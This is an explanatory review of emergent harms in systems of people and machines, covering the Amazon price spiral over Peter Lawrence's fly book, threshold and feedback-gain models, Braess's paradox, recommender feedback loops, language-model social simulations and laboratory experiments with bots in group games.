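# Emergent harms from collective human-machine systems

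## What makes a harm collective and emergent

A *human-machine collective* consists of many people and automated systems whose actions affect one another, studied as one system. Examples include a social platform with its users, ranking software and automated accounts, and a share market in which programs place many of the orders. An *emergent harm* arises from the interaction of the parts of such a collective, and nobody could infer it from any part alone. It can happen even when nobody has done wrong and no machine is broken, so checking each person's intentions and each program's code separately may reveal no fault.

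A small case from Amazon shows the whole mechanism, because the prices that drove it were public. In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. The two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), $2,198,177.95. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes reloading the page until he worked out why the prices were so high.

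A seller called profnath had the cheaper copy, and one called bordeebook had the more expensive one. Once a day, profnath's software reset its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's software reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Ten rounds multiplied them by 10.8, and twenty rounds would multiply them by about 116. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), drawing on CNN, reports that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April. Ten rounds from $2,198,177.95 come to $23.7 million, the peak price on 18 April. If the same two rules had been running all along, the climb from about $106 to the first price the laboratory saw would have taken about 41 rounds, or six weeks, during which apparently neither seller checked the prices.

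Each rule is unremarkable by itself. Against a rival who always asks $10.00, profnath's rule sets a price of $9.98 and bordeebook's sets $12.71, and neither price changes after that. Undercutting like profnath's is common. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon sellers use third-party software to keep their prices, for example, $1 below their rivals'. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and charged 27% more because it would have to buy one elsewhere to fill an order, which would be a sensible rule for a middleman.

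The end of the episode was close to a controlled test. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, which is again 1.27059 times as much. The multiplier that had helped to push the book past $23 million now produced an ordinary price, because profnath's price had stopped climbing. The earlier increase did not depend on an unusual markup. With profnath charging 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, any bordeebook multiplier above about 1.0017 would have sent prices up, though a smaller one would have done so more slowly.

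Eisen remarks that neither program had a sanity check. A price ceiling in either one would have stopped the climb, but the lack of a ceiling was not enough to cause it, since a seller whose rivals hold their prices steady could run for years without one and never notice. The damage was slight, and Eisen mentions no buyer.

### Terms

A *feedback loop* is a process whose output becomes part of its next input, so that a change can grow or die away. The two pricing rules formed a loop, and the change grew because the product of their multipliers exceeded 1. A *cascade* is a chain in which each actor's move prompts others to act, as when one person's repost leads some followers to repost, and then some of those followers' own followers. Unlike the booksellers' loop, which involved the same two parties throughout, a cascade draws in new ones.

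*Amplification* is the extra reach or strength that a system gives to a message or behaviour, measured against a stated baseline. The baseline is often the weakest part of a claim about amplification. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) say that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the 2010 flash crash, a sudden plunge in US share prices, but made it worse by amplifying the volatility. The baseline for that claim is a milder crash that nobody observed.

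An *AI agent* is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as a web browser, over many steps towards a goal. Older writing uses the term more broadly. *Machine behaviour*, by Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, applies it to any algorithm that makes decisions, simple or complex. That would include the booksellers' software, which is just a program under the narrower definition. A *swarm* is a large group of AI agents that share information or divide work among themselves.

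Writers disagree about how much surprise "emergent" requires. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole that one cannot deduce or explain from the single components. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) requires only that effects of feedback, adaptation and interaction are not easily predictable from the components. On a strict reading of the first definition, the fly book's price spiral is not emergent, because anyone who knows both pricing rules can multiply them and foresee it. Excluding this case would be strange, so a more useful condition is that no component shows the harm when examined alone. An observer who sees all the parts could then foresee some emergent harms, but there is seldom such an observer. Neither bookseller had access to the other's rule. Rahwan and colleagues add that companies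 usually keep the code of important algorithms secret, and that even having the code may not help much in predicting what a program will do among others.

### Misuse, malfunction and the plain sum

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI, sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, categories that may overlap. Emergent harm falls mostly under systemic risks, but it is not clearly separate from the other two.

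*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which codes 1,901 AI incidents, applies the label "misuse" when someone uses a system against its evident purpose, including when the system worked as designed but a person turned it to harm. If one operator secretly runs a few thousand fake accounts on a social platform to push a false story, that is misuse, because the deception is deliberate. Yet such accounts do rather little by themselves. In figures for Twitter that Tsvetkova and colleagues cite, 76% of interactions were between humans, 19% went from bots to humans, and only 3% went from humans to bots. The bots mostly retweet, and they attract fewer followers than people do. They gain what reach they have by pestering well-connected users and skewing the platform's recommendations. In one of the reviewed studies, bots linked equally to true and false stories from unreliable sites, while people preferred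 the false ones. The lie and the accounts are therefore misuse, but how far the lie travels is a property of the collective. Deleting the accounts stops that operator but leaves the same users and recommendation system in place for the next one.

A malfunction has its cause inside one system, where a good enough test of that system could find it. A single faulty model that everybody uses is a borderline case. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a leading language model with systematically biased outputs, whose errors spread at once through hiring, lending and content moderation. The bias is a malfunction, and an audit of the model could reveal it. But an applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can normally try another, and if every employer screens with the same model, the others will wrongly reject the applicant too. Neither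 testing the model nor inspecting any one employer would reveal this loss of alternatives. This is *correlated failure*, in which many parts fail together because they share a cause. It is collective but only weakly emergent, since the employers need not react to one another. When the parts of a system do react to one another, their failures can form a feedback loop, and the harm is then clearly emergent. For example, similar trading programs may sell on the same news and then sell again because prices have fallen.

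The law has also had trouble separating collective harms from those of a single component. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that make it a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this ties the risk to a property of one component, even though decades of research on finance found that interactions were what mattered. The example of two one-line pricing rules illustrates their objection well, because each rule is so simple on its own.

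Emergent harms also differ from harms that simply add up. If a clumsy web form wastes a minute of ten thousand people's time each, the total harm is ten thousand minutes, and sparing one person reduces it by one minute. *Whose Risks Count?* codes any harm that exists only in aggregate as systemic, which does not separate this case from an emergent one. Hacker and colleagues separate the two with the criterion that collective harms exceed the sum of the individual impacts.

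*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a case that is hard to classify, in which AI makes some small actions so easy that they overwhelm systems built for human-scale input. For example, a complaints office that can answer 100 letters a day has no backlog if it receives 90. If people start drafting letters with AI and 180 arrive each day, all of them legitimate, the backlog grows by 80 a day. After a month, a new letter waits 24 days, even if someone wrote it by hand. Only the number of letters has changed, but the harm is emergent, if only just, because the delay each letter causes depends on how many others there are. An extra letter delays no one while the office can keep up, but once it can't, each letter delays all those behind it. If people who hear nothing write again, there is also a feedback loop.

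### How machines change what a group does

Groups of people produced panics, bubbles and rumours long before computers, so the question is what machines add. Tsvetkova and colleagues distinguish three ways that adding machines changes a group's outcome, which they call first-, second- and third-order differences.

Machines tend to be faster, more precise and more persistent than people. They often use information from the whole system, while a person sees only a small part of it, and they adapt less and yield less to social pressure. These differences change the outcome even if the people involved behave exactly as before, unaware that machines are present. A bookseller setting prices by hand, for example, would presumably have stopped raising the price of a book well before it reached a million dollars.

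The second-order difference is that people treat machines differently from how they treat other people: they cooperate less with them, share less, and judge their mistakes more harshly. In online auctions, novices who lose to "sniping" programs, which bid at the last moment, become less likely to enter another auction. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment that separated the first- and second-order differences. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. They played with either a human or a bot, and the experimenters told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots elicited more cooperation than humans did, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots.

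Machines also interact with other machines, as the two pricing programs did, and a strange pattern of interaction is not necessarily a harm. Yasseri and colleagues cite maintenance bots on Wikipedia, which undid one another's edits over long periods, as an example of persistent conflict between programs. But the 2024 review, which shares an author with their paper, attributes most of these reversals to routine upkeep or to disagreements between the bots' human owners.

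The third-order difference, which is the least obvious, is that the presence of machines changes how people treat each other. In small teams, a robot that voiced vulnerability made the human members more likely to admit mistakes and to console one another. In experimental markets, the presence of trading programs led human traders to act more rationally, which reduced price bubbles. Merely suspecting that a machine is present can change people's behaviour, even if none is.

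Several of these examples are benign, and the review lists gains in market efficiency, cooperation and forecasting alongside the harms. It is a narrative review whose examples were selected without a systematic search, so it can show that each kind of effect exists but not how often the harms outweigh the gains.

### Origins of the research and kinds of evidence

The idea that people and technology form one system is older than this software. Yasseri and colleagues trace it to sociotechnical research on work, beginning with Trist and Bamforth's 1951 study of coal mining, which treated the results of work as depending on both its social and its technical organisation. The tools for analysing outcomes that differ from the sum of individual acts came from the study of complex systems, and the notion of systemic risk, the breakdown of a whole system as opposed to its parts, came from finance.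 In 2019 Rahwan and colleagues proposed "machine behaviour" as a separate field. They argued that engineers mostly test whether a program does its job, and that somebody should also observe programs in their surroundings, as biologists observe animals, studying single machines, machines together, and machines among people. The 2024 review, whose journal version is titled *A new sociology of humans and machines*, focused on groups that include both people and machines.

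The field's methods establish different things. A mathematical model or simulation can prove that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an outcome, as the multiplication above does for runaway prices, but not that real sellers follow such rules. Laboratory experiments isolate a cause by random assignment, usually in groups far smaller than a platform's. Audits and activity records show what people and programs did in their natural setting but often leave the cause open. Randomized experiments on working platforms can in principle identify causes in that setting, but users influence one another, so the treatment may also affect people outside the treated group through friends who are in it. Researchers call this *interference*.

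Case reports of violence can trace one chain of events closely, but they leave out the many similar posts that were not followed by violence. Market records give exact prices but little evidence of motives. Eisen calculated the seller bordeebook's price multiplier to six decimal places but still had to guess what it was for. He also thought it impossible that he had stumbled on the only such price spiral, which is plausible, but one listing cannot settle it. Researchers can rerun the same group of AI agents with one member or one rule changed, which no one can do with a society. The results hold for the models and set-up tested, but developers replace the models within months.

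## Mathematical models and simulations

### Thresholds

A crowd's behavior can depend on small differences between its members that are lost in an average. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) assigns each person in a crowd a *threshold*, the number of others who must join a riot before that person does. An instigator has a threshold of 0. Cautious people have high thresholds, and they join late because the risk of arrest falls as the riot grows.

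In Granovetter's model of a riot, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. In one example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but nobody joins the instigator and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

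Let F(x) be the share of the crowd with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) the share rioting after t rounds. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing at the first level where F(r) = r. Evenly spaced thresholds can produce sudden jumps, and Granovetter found that a bell-shaped distribution can too. With an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) below about 12.2, the riot stops at around six people or fewer. With a standard deviation just above that value, nearly everybody joins.

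Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Suppose that a city's population has evenly spread thresholds and that crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of those crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14% will contain one instigator but nobody with the next threshold up. So just over half of the crowds will have at most one rioter, even though they all come from the same city and have the same grievances. When one town riots and another does not, there may be no difference between their populations that explains it.

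The following illustration is not from Granovetter's paper, and adds a social platform to his model. Suppose that people follow events through a feed that makes each participant look like two. In the crowd where the riot stopped at one person, the instigator now looks like two people, so both people with threshold 2 join. These three look like six, so four more join, and participation grows from 1 to 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and finally 100. The feed only doubles the apparent number of participants, but the final number is a hundred times larger than it was without the feed.

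The feed produces the same sequence in the original crowd, but everybody there would have rioted without it, with one more person joining each round. A researcher who studied only that crowd would conclude that feeds speed riots up but don't cause them. Doubling also doesn't set off every crowd. If the people with thresholds 1 and 2 both had threshold 3 instead, the riot would again end with the instigator. A feed that showed only half of the participants would stop even the original crowd at one rioter.

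Granovetter similarly modeled the influence of friendship. He considers a man who will join a riot once half the crowd has, and supposes that 48 of 100 people are rioting. If the man has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting, and gives friends double weight, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Friends who hold back also count double, whereas a social media feed is likely to underrepresent people who stay at home, since they seldom post about it.

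The model takes people's thresholds for joining as given. This is a serious gap for studying platforms, because a platform might change how willing people are to join as well as how many participants they see.

### Feedback gain

The *gain* g describes how strongly a feedback loop responds to its own output. Each unit of activity leads to g more units in the next round, so one initial unit leads to g, then g², then g³, and so on. The total, including the initial unit, approaches 1/(1 − g) if g is below 1 and grows without limit if g is 1 or more.

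Suppose 100 people repost a message of their own accord, and ranking software responds by showing it to more people. If every ten reposts lead to five more, g is 0.5 and the message ends up with 200 reposts. If every ten lead to nine more, g is 0.9 and it ends up with 1,000. A small change in g matters more when g is closer to 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total by about 11%, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it.

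High-gain loops also take longer to show their full effect. If the initial push counts as the first round, four rounds produce 94% of the eventual total when g is 0.5, but only 34% when g is 0.9. A brief trial of a new ranking rule would therefore underestimate its effect most when the effect is largest.

The two pricing programs on Amazon had a gain of 1.268 per round. In Granovetter's evenly spaced crowd, the gain is exactly 1 because each new rioter brings in one more. The feed raises the gain to 2, so the additions run 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Swapping one person reduced the initial gain to zero. A formula with a constant gain g cannot represent such a gap, and it also ignores that crowds and audiences are finite. In practice, growth "without limit" continues until something outside the formula stops it.

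### Braess's paradox

People can also harm one another without imitation, by getting in each other's way. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess found that adding a road to a network can make every journey slower.

In the usual textbook example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through town A or through town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order, first wide and then narrow. The drivers divide evenly, 2,000 on each route, and everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

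Then the authorities open a link from A to B, so short that it takes no time to drive. The first driver to use it takes both narrow roads and arrives in 40 minutes. Others follow. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, still less than 45, so every driver has a reason to use both narrow roads whatever the rest do. Every trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Going back to an old route would take 85, so nobody does.

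The link lengthens the journey only when there are more than 3,000 drivers. With 2,000 drivers instead of 4,000, it would cut the journey from 55 minutes to 40, so an engineer who tested it in light traffic would find nothing wrong.

Navigation apps can have the same effect as the new road. Suppose that the link had always existed, but that only drivers with an app knew about it. The same arithmetic gives these journey times in minutes:

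| Drivers with the app | Their journey | Everyone else's | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

App users always have shorter journeys than other drivers, so a trial that compared the two groups would show a benefit from the app at every level of uptake. Yet once more than 2,500 drivers have the app, its users are worse off than they were before anyone had it. The trial would be subject to interference, because each app user lengthens the journeys of the drivers in the comparison group. More accurate information would not help, because the link really is each driver's fastest choice. To reach the lowest possible average journey time, 64.7 minutes, the app would have to send 500 drivers over the link and the other 3,500 onto routes that take 22.5 minutes longer.

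*Informational Braess' Paradox* (2016) is a theoretical study of cases in which drivers' information about the roads changes but the roads themselves do not. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) and *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox* (2020) also use model networks to study the paradox when drivers have modern traffic information. Whether apps slow down drivers in a particular city depends on its roads and traffic, and only measurements there could settle the question.

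### Recommenders trained on their own effects

When a system has too many parts for such arithmetic, researchers simulate it by having a computer apply the rules to each part step by step. Recommendation software is a natural subject for simulation because it contains an obvious loop, in which the software learns from what people choose and people choose partly from what it has recommended.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users. Ten new items arrive at each step, and each user picks one item. The choice depends on how much the user expects to enjoy the item and on its place in the recommended list. Second place counts about 0.57 times as much as first, and tenth place 0.16 times as much. The users' tastes never change, but the recommender's only data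 are the picks, which don't show whether a user chose an item for its appeal or its position.

To isolate the effect of the feedback loop, the simulation ran each recommender in two ways. In one, the recommender trained once, after 50 steps in which users saw only new items in random order. In the other, it retrained at every step after the tenth, so it was soon learning from choices it had influenced. The loop made users' choices more alike, and more retraining increased the effect, but there was no matching gain in how much users enjoyed what they picked. The users who fared worst relative to others had also become most like their neighbours. The simulation included a perfect recommender for comparison, because people with similar tastes would pick similar things even with perfect recommendations. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation toolkit that reimplements the experiment, reports that the loop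 made users more alike than recommendations matched to their real preferences would have done.

Behaviour narrows in that simulation, whereas *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) models users' interests themselves as shifting in response to what they see. It calls the system degenerate when those interests go to extremes. The mathematical analysis covers a recommender's accuracy, how much it explores by showing items at random, and how fast its stock of items grows. A perfectly accurate recommender often leads to extremes quickly. The best remedies in the model are to keep showing some items at random and to let the stock grow at least in proportion to time. Improving accuracy, which engineers usually measure, may therefore make the collective outcome worse. However, this conclusion depends on an assumed rule for how interests change, which is hard to check because nobody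 observes interests directly.

Later simulations start from real consumption records, and their results have been less clear-cut. Using Amazon purchase histories, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* that the feedback loop made each person's purchases more varied, while purchases as a whole concentrated on a few popular items. Both can happen if a recommender introduces everybody to the same five unfamiliar products, since each shopper's basket then becomes more varied but also more like everyone else's.

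About four months later, the same group revised half of that finding in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They simulated 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm, and varied how often people followed recommendations. At the end of a run, people who followed recommendations more often did tend to have more varied consumption. But when the group held that rate fixed, each person's variety fell over time, with every recommender and in both data sets. The earlier gain appeared because the group had compared different communities at one moment instead of following one community through time. Demand still often concentrated on popular items, depending on the recommender and the market.

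How often simulated shoppers followed recommendations mainly affected the starting level of variety and had much less effect on the decline itself. When the shoppers choose for themselves, 80% of the items they consider are either currently popular or ones they have bought before, so past purchases shape later ones and variety narrows. Some of the decline may come from this assumption and would then occur even without a recommender.

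### A simulated platform with language-model users

The users in these simulations follow formulas. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, replaced the formulas with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which played 500 users of a small social network. Each user had a profile based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, with details such as age, income, religion and party. The model added an occupation and hobbies. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow somebody. Each user's timeline held ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five from other accounts.

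Three familiar problems appeared over five runs. Users segregated by party, with about 92% of follower links joining users of the same political group. Attention was very unequal, with a tenth of users holding 75–80% of all followers and a tenth of posts receiving 90% of reposts. More partisan users also had slightly more followers and reposts. The correlation between partisanship and followers averaged 0.11 and was 0.01 in one run. At the average correlation, partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in followers.

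Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, each in a more extreme form than a real company would probably adopt. The table shows the largest following any user gathered, averaged over five runs, and the other main effects.

| Change to the platform | Largest following | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | – |
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | Attention much more equal; partisans gain more influence; segregation no lower |
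| Show widely reposted posts less | 132 | Attention somewhat more equal |
| Show more posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Favour posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | 168 | Partisans lose much of their advantage; 13% of links cross party lines instead of 8%; attention slightly less equal |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting; same network structure |
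| Hide user biographies | 192 | Little change |

No remedy dealt with all three problems, and the two with the clearest benefits each made something else worse. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the time-ordered feed helped partisans because extreme posts stand out more when nothing filters the rest. The feed that favoured empathy and reasoning concentrated attention on the few posts that scored well.

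They conclude that the problems arise without recommendation algorithms, and may therefore lie in the basic design of social media. But their main runs used a simple form of engagement ranking, because the program chose the five posts from strangers in each timeline from those with high engagement. The time-ordered version, which drops this selection, is the better test. Party segregation and the partisans' advantage both persisted in it, so neither depends on engagement ranking in this simulation. Much of the inequality did depend on it, as the Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everybody has the same number and 1 when one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51.

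Larooij and Törnberg attribute the problems to a loop between reposting and following. People repost what provokes them, reposts introduce other users to new accounts, and the accounts those users follow determine what they see next. This explanation is plausible, but the simulation did not test it directly, because none of the six remedies removed reposts or stopped them from introducing people to new accounts.

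### What models can show

Proving that a mechanism can produce a harm by itself is most useful when it refutes a common belief, such as that a riot needs a crowd of radicals or that a new road can only improve traffic. The proof does not establish that the mechanism caused a real case, because different causes can produce the same outcome. For example, all 100 people in a square might riot because each joined once enough others had, or because each separately heard the same news.

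*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), a review of simulations with language-model users, describes an older dispute about modelling. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling produced segregated neighbourhoods in a model that contained only residents' preferences about their neighbours. Critics objected that the model made segregation look natural and left out causes such as redlining, lenders' refusal to serve Black neighbourhoods. The model correctly showed that preferences could produce segregation, but it could not show how much of the segregation in real cities they had caused.

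Language models complicate this, because nobody can list the rules that such a simulated user follows. If segregation appears, it may come from the design of the platform or from how the language model portrays Democrats and Republicans. *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024) reports that when language models choose who befriends whom, political similarity affects friendships more than it does in real networks. Adding interests written by the model did not help, because the interests were politically stereotyped too. Larooij and Törnberg's users had hobbies written in the same way, so their figure of 92% may depend a good deal on the language model. The model may also reproduce echo chambers because its training data includes thousands of articles about them.

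The simulations err in different directions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that simulated discussions often drift towards consensus because developers have trained the models to be agreeable. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) says that such simulations have produced realistic results, including clustering by politics, but have difficulty reproducing toxic behaviour. A simulation could therefore exaggerate how much some people avoid others while understating how badly people treat each other.

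A small error in modelling individual behaviour can become a large one when the simulated people influence each other. Larooij and Törnberg's review describes a simulation of Reddit, a discussion site, in which an early like or dislike on a comment swayed later users more strongly than it sways real people. If people have a gain of 0.8 and their simulated counterparts 0.9, the gain formula gives a simulated response of ten times the initial push instead of five.

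The review, published as *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2026), found 35 simulations of this type and examined how their makers had checked them. Fourteen relied mainly on a resemblance to well-known social patterns, without measuring how close it was. Twelve relied mainly on human or human-like judges, who were sometimes the researchers or another language model. Twelve used comparison with human data as a main check. In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) argue that an agent's convincing performance of a role is not evidence that people in that role would behave the same way. According to *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), nobody has yet convincingly shown that populations of simulated users match the attitudes and group differences of the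 people they represent.

Simulation results can also depend on seemingly minor details. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In one model, changing only the formatting of a player's character description shifted the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points, over 30 runs per format. In another model, the same change shifted it by one point. In a simulated echo chamber, measures of polarization varied with the initial links between like-minded users and with which users held the best-connected positions. Ye and colleagues propose matching the amount of checking to the claim, with little needed to suggest a hypothesis, more to explain a mechanism, and the most to recommend a policy.

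Larooij and Törnberg answer the objection they helped to formulate by saying that they never meant to copy a real platform, only to build the smallest one that shows the known patterns. They call their findings a starting point for further inquiry. They repeated the main runs, though apparently not the remedies, with two other language models and got the same general patterns. Each run took several hours, which limited how many variations they could try. They point out that records of a real platform cannot show what would have happened under a different design, and that companies have restricted researchers' access to their data.

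This is a fair defence of the simulation as a source of ideas, but a weaker one of the conclusion that reform will require rethinking how platforms work. That conclusion is a claim about a mechanism and, through the six remedies, about policy. By the standards of their own review, matching well-known patterns is one of the weaker checks. Finding out how a time-ordered feed affects people requires experiments on people, and researchers have run several on working platforms.

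One way to test a simulation is to compare its simulated users with real ones. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real Twitter posts and tried several ways of drawing attention to reliable news. Without any change, 1.1% of the users' likes, comments, reposts and follows involved news. Replacing two posts in each feed with news raised this to 7.6%, and moving those two posts near the top raised it to 40.8%. The effect of adding news was in the same direction as in an earlier experiment on people and similar in size per unit of added news, although that experiment measured news watching rather than likes and other actions.

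They recommend using such simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, but say the simulations cannot replace those tests. The comparison supports that modest use, but it covers only the addition of news and not the much larger effect of position. The position effect could be peculiar to language models, since each simulated user received the whole feed at once instead of scrolling through it. The feeds were also random samples of existing posts, so one simulated user's actions never changed what another saw. The comparison therefore tests how an individual responds to a feed, but not the loops and cascades through which those responses build on one another.

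## Laboratory experiments with people and machines

Experimenters can study how loops and cascades form among real people by starting several separate groups from the same point and comparing where they end up. Outside the laboratory, events happen only once, so nobody can check whether a hit song would have succeeded again under the same starting conditions.

### One list of songs, eight charts

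In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Two successive experiments drew 14,341 people, mostly young Americans. In each, the site randomly sent a fifth of its visitors to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else went to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where the site also showed how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the counts began at zero.

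*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that song downloads were more unequal in every world than in the independent group. In the first experiment, which showed the songs in random order, the worlds' Gini coefficients ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. In the second, which sorted the songs by number of downloads, they ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, compared with 0.19 in the independent group.

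Different songs also became hits in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's appeal by its downloads in the independent group. They found that the most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The worlds had the same songs and interchangeable audiences, so knowing more about the songs or the listeners would not have let anyone predict a particular world's chart. The counts gave each visitor real and often useful information, but the more people relied on them, the less the final counts reflected what listeners would have chosen on their own.

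The sorted list is a crude form of engagement ranking, and it had a large effect on individuals. Without sorting, people had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to an average one. Sorting changed those chances to almost 50% and about 5%. Some of that change may be due to position alone, because a sorted list puts the popular songs where visitors look first. The independent group saw the songs in random order, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of other people's opinions. The two experiments also recruited differently (36% of participants were female in the first and 74% in the second). The charts varied about 50% more between worlds in the second experiment, but that difference narrowly missed conventional statistical significance.

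Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 older and more international participants, split between two worlds and an independent group. Inequality in the worlds was about as high as before. The two worlds' charts again differed by more than chance would explain, though apparently by less than in the earlier experiment. Salganik and Watts suspect the gap shrank because these participants listened to an average of 7.2 songs each instead of 3.5, so fewer good songs went unheard. If they are right, a popularity chart depends less on luck when its users try more things for themselves.

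*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a harsher test, in which experimenters inverted the apparent popularity of songs in an online music market with 12,207 participants overall. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not sustain itself across the market as a whole.

### Bots that help a group out of a deadlock

Machines can also improve a group's performance. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people online for a colouring game. Each of 230 networks had 20 positions. Players saw only their neighbours' colours and chose green, orange or purple, trying to differ from every neighbour. Everyone's pay depended on how quickly their network eliminated all clashes, with a limit of five minutes.

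A group can get stuck even when everybody plays sensibly. Suppose two neighbours are both green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. Whatever colour either of them picks will clash with someone, so neither can reduce the number of clashes by switching. One of the other neighbours would have to change first, but that player may have no clash and so no reason to change.

In most of the networks, three bots took the place of three people. The bots chose a colour at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time, depending on the condition, and otherwise chose the colour with the fewest clashes. The experimenters put them in the best-connected positions, the least-connected positions or random ones. Only one of the nine combinations, 10% randomness in the best-connected positions, clearly beat the all-human groups. Its median time to a solution was 103.1 seconds, compared with 232.4 for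 the all-human groups, and 17 of its 20 groups finished in time, compared with 20 of 30 all-human groups.

Bots with no randomness reduced clashes but made deadlocks last longer. Bots that were 30% random broke deadlocks but created more clashes overall. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, a simulation of the game without people, likewise found that a group needs some randomness but never settles down if it has too much. Bots that were 10% random also changed how people played with each other, and deadlocks became shorter even between people with no link to a bot. Players were less satisfied with their neighbours the more random the bots were, so choosing bots by surveying the players would have led to the wrong choice.

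The difference in solution times had a p-value of 0.015, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 1.5% of the time. The experimenters made nine such comparisons, which weakens this evidence, since a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. But they then ran 20 more networks with 340 new people who knew that bots were present. The solution times were statistically indistinguishable from those of the earlier groups with 10% bots, which makes a fluke less likely.

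### Bots and cooperation

Everybody in the colouring game wants the same outcome, but in the prisoner's dilemma the players' interests partly conflict. Yasseri and colleagues recount that in the 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, bots lost their advantage in eliciting cooperation once people knew they were bots. Requiring bots to identify themselves would protect people from deception, but in this game it would also reduce cooperation.

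Disclosure does not always have that drawback. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,024 people in 64 networks played a public-goods game, where players decide whether to pay for something that benefits others. Cooperation in such games usually declines, but when bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end. A single simple bot could be enough to increase cooperation, and the bots were effective even when people knew they were bots.

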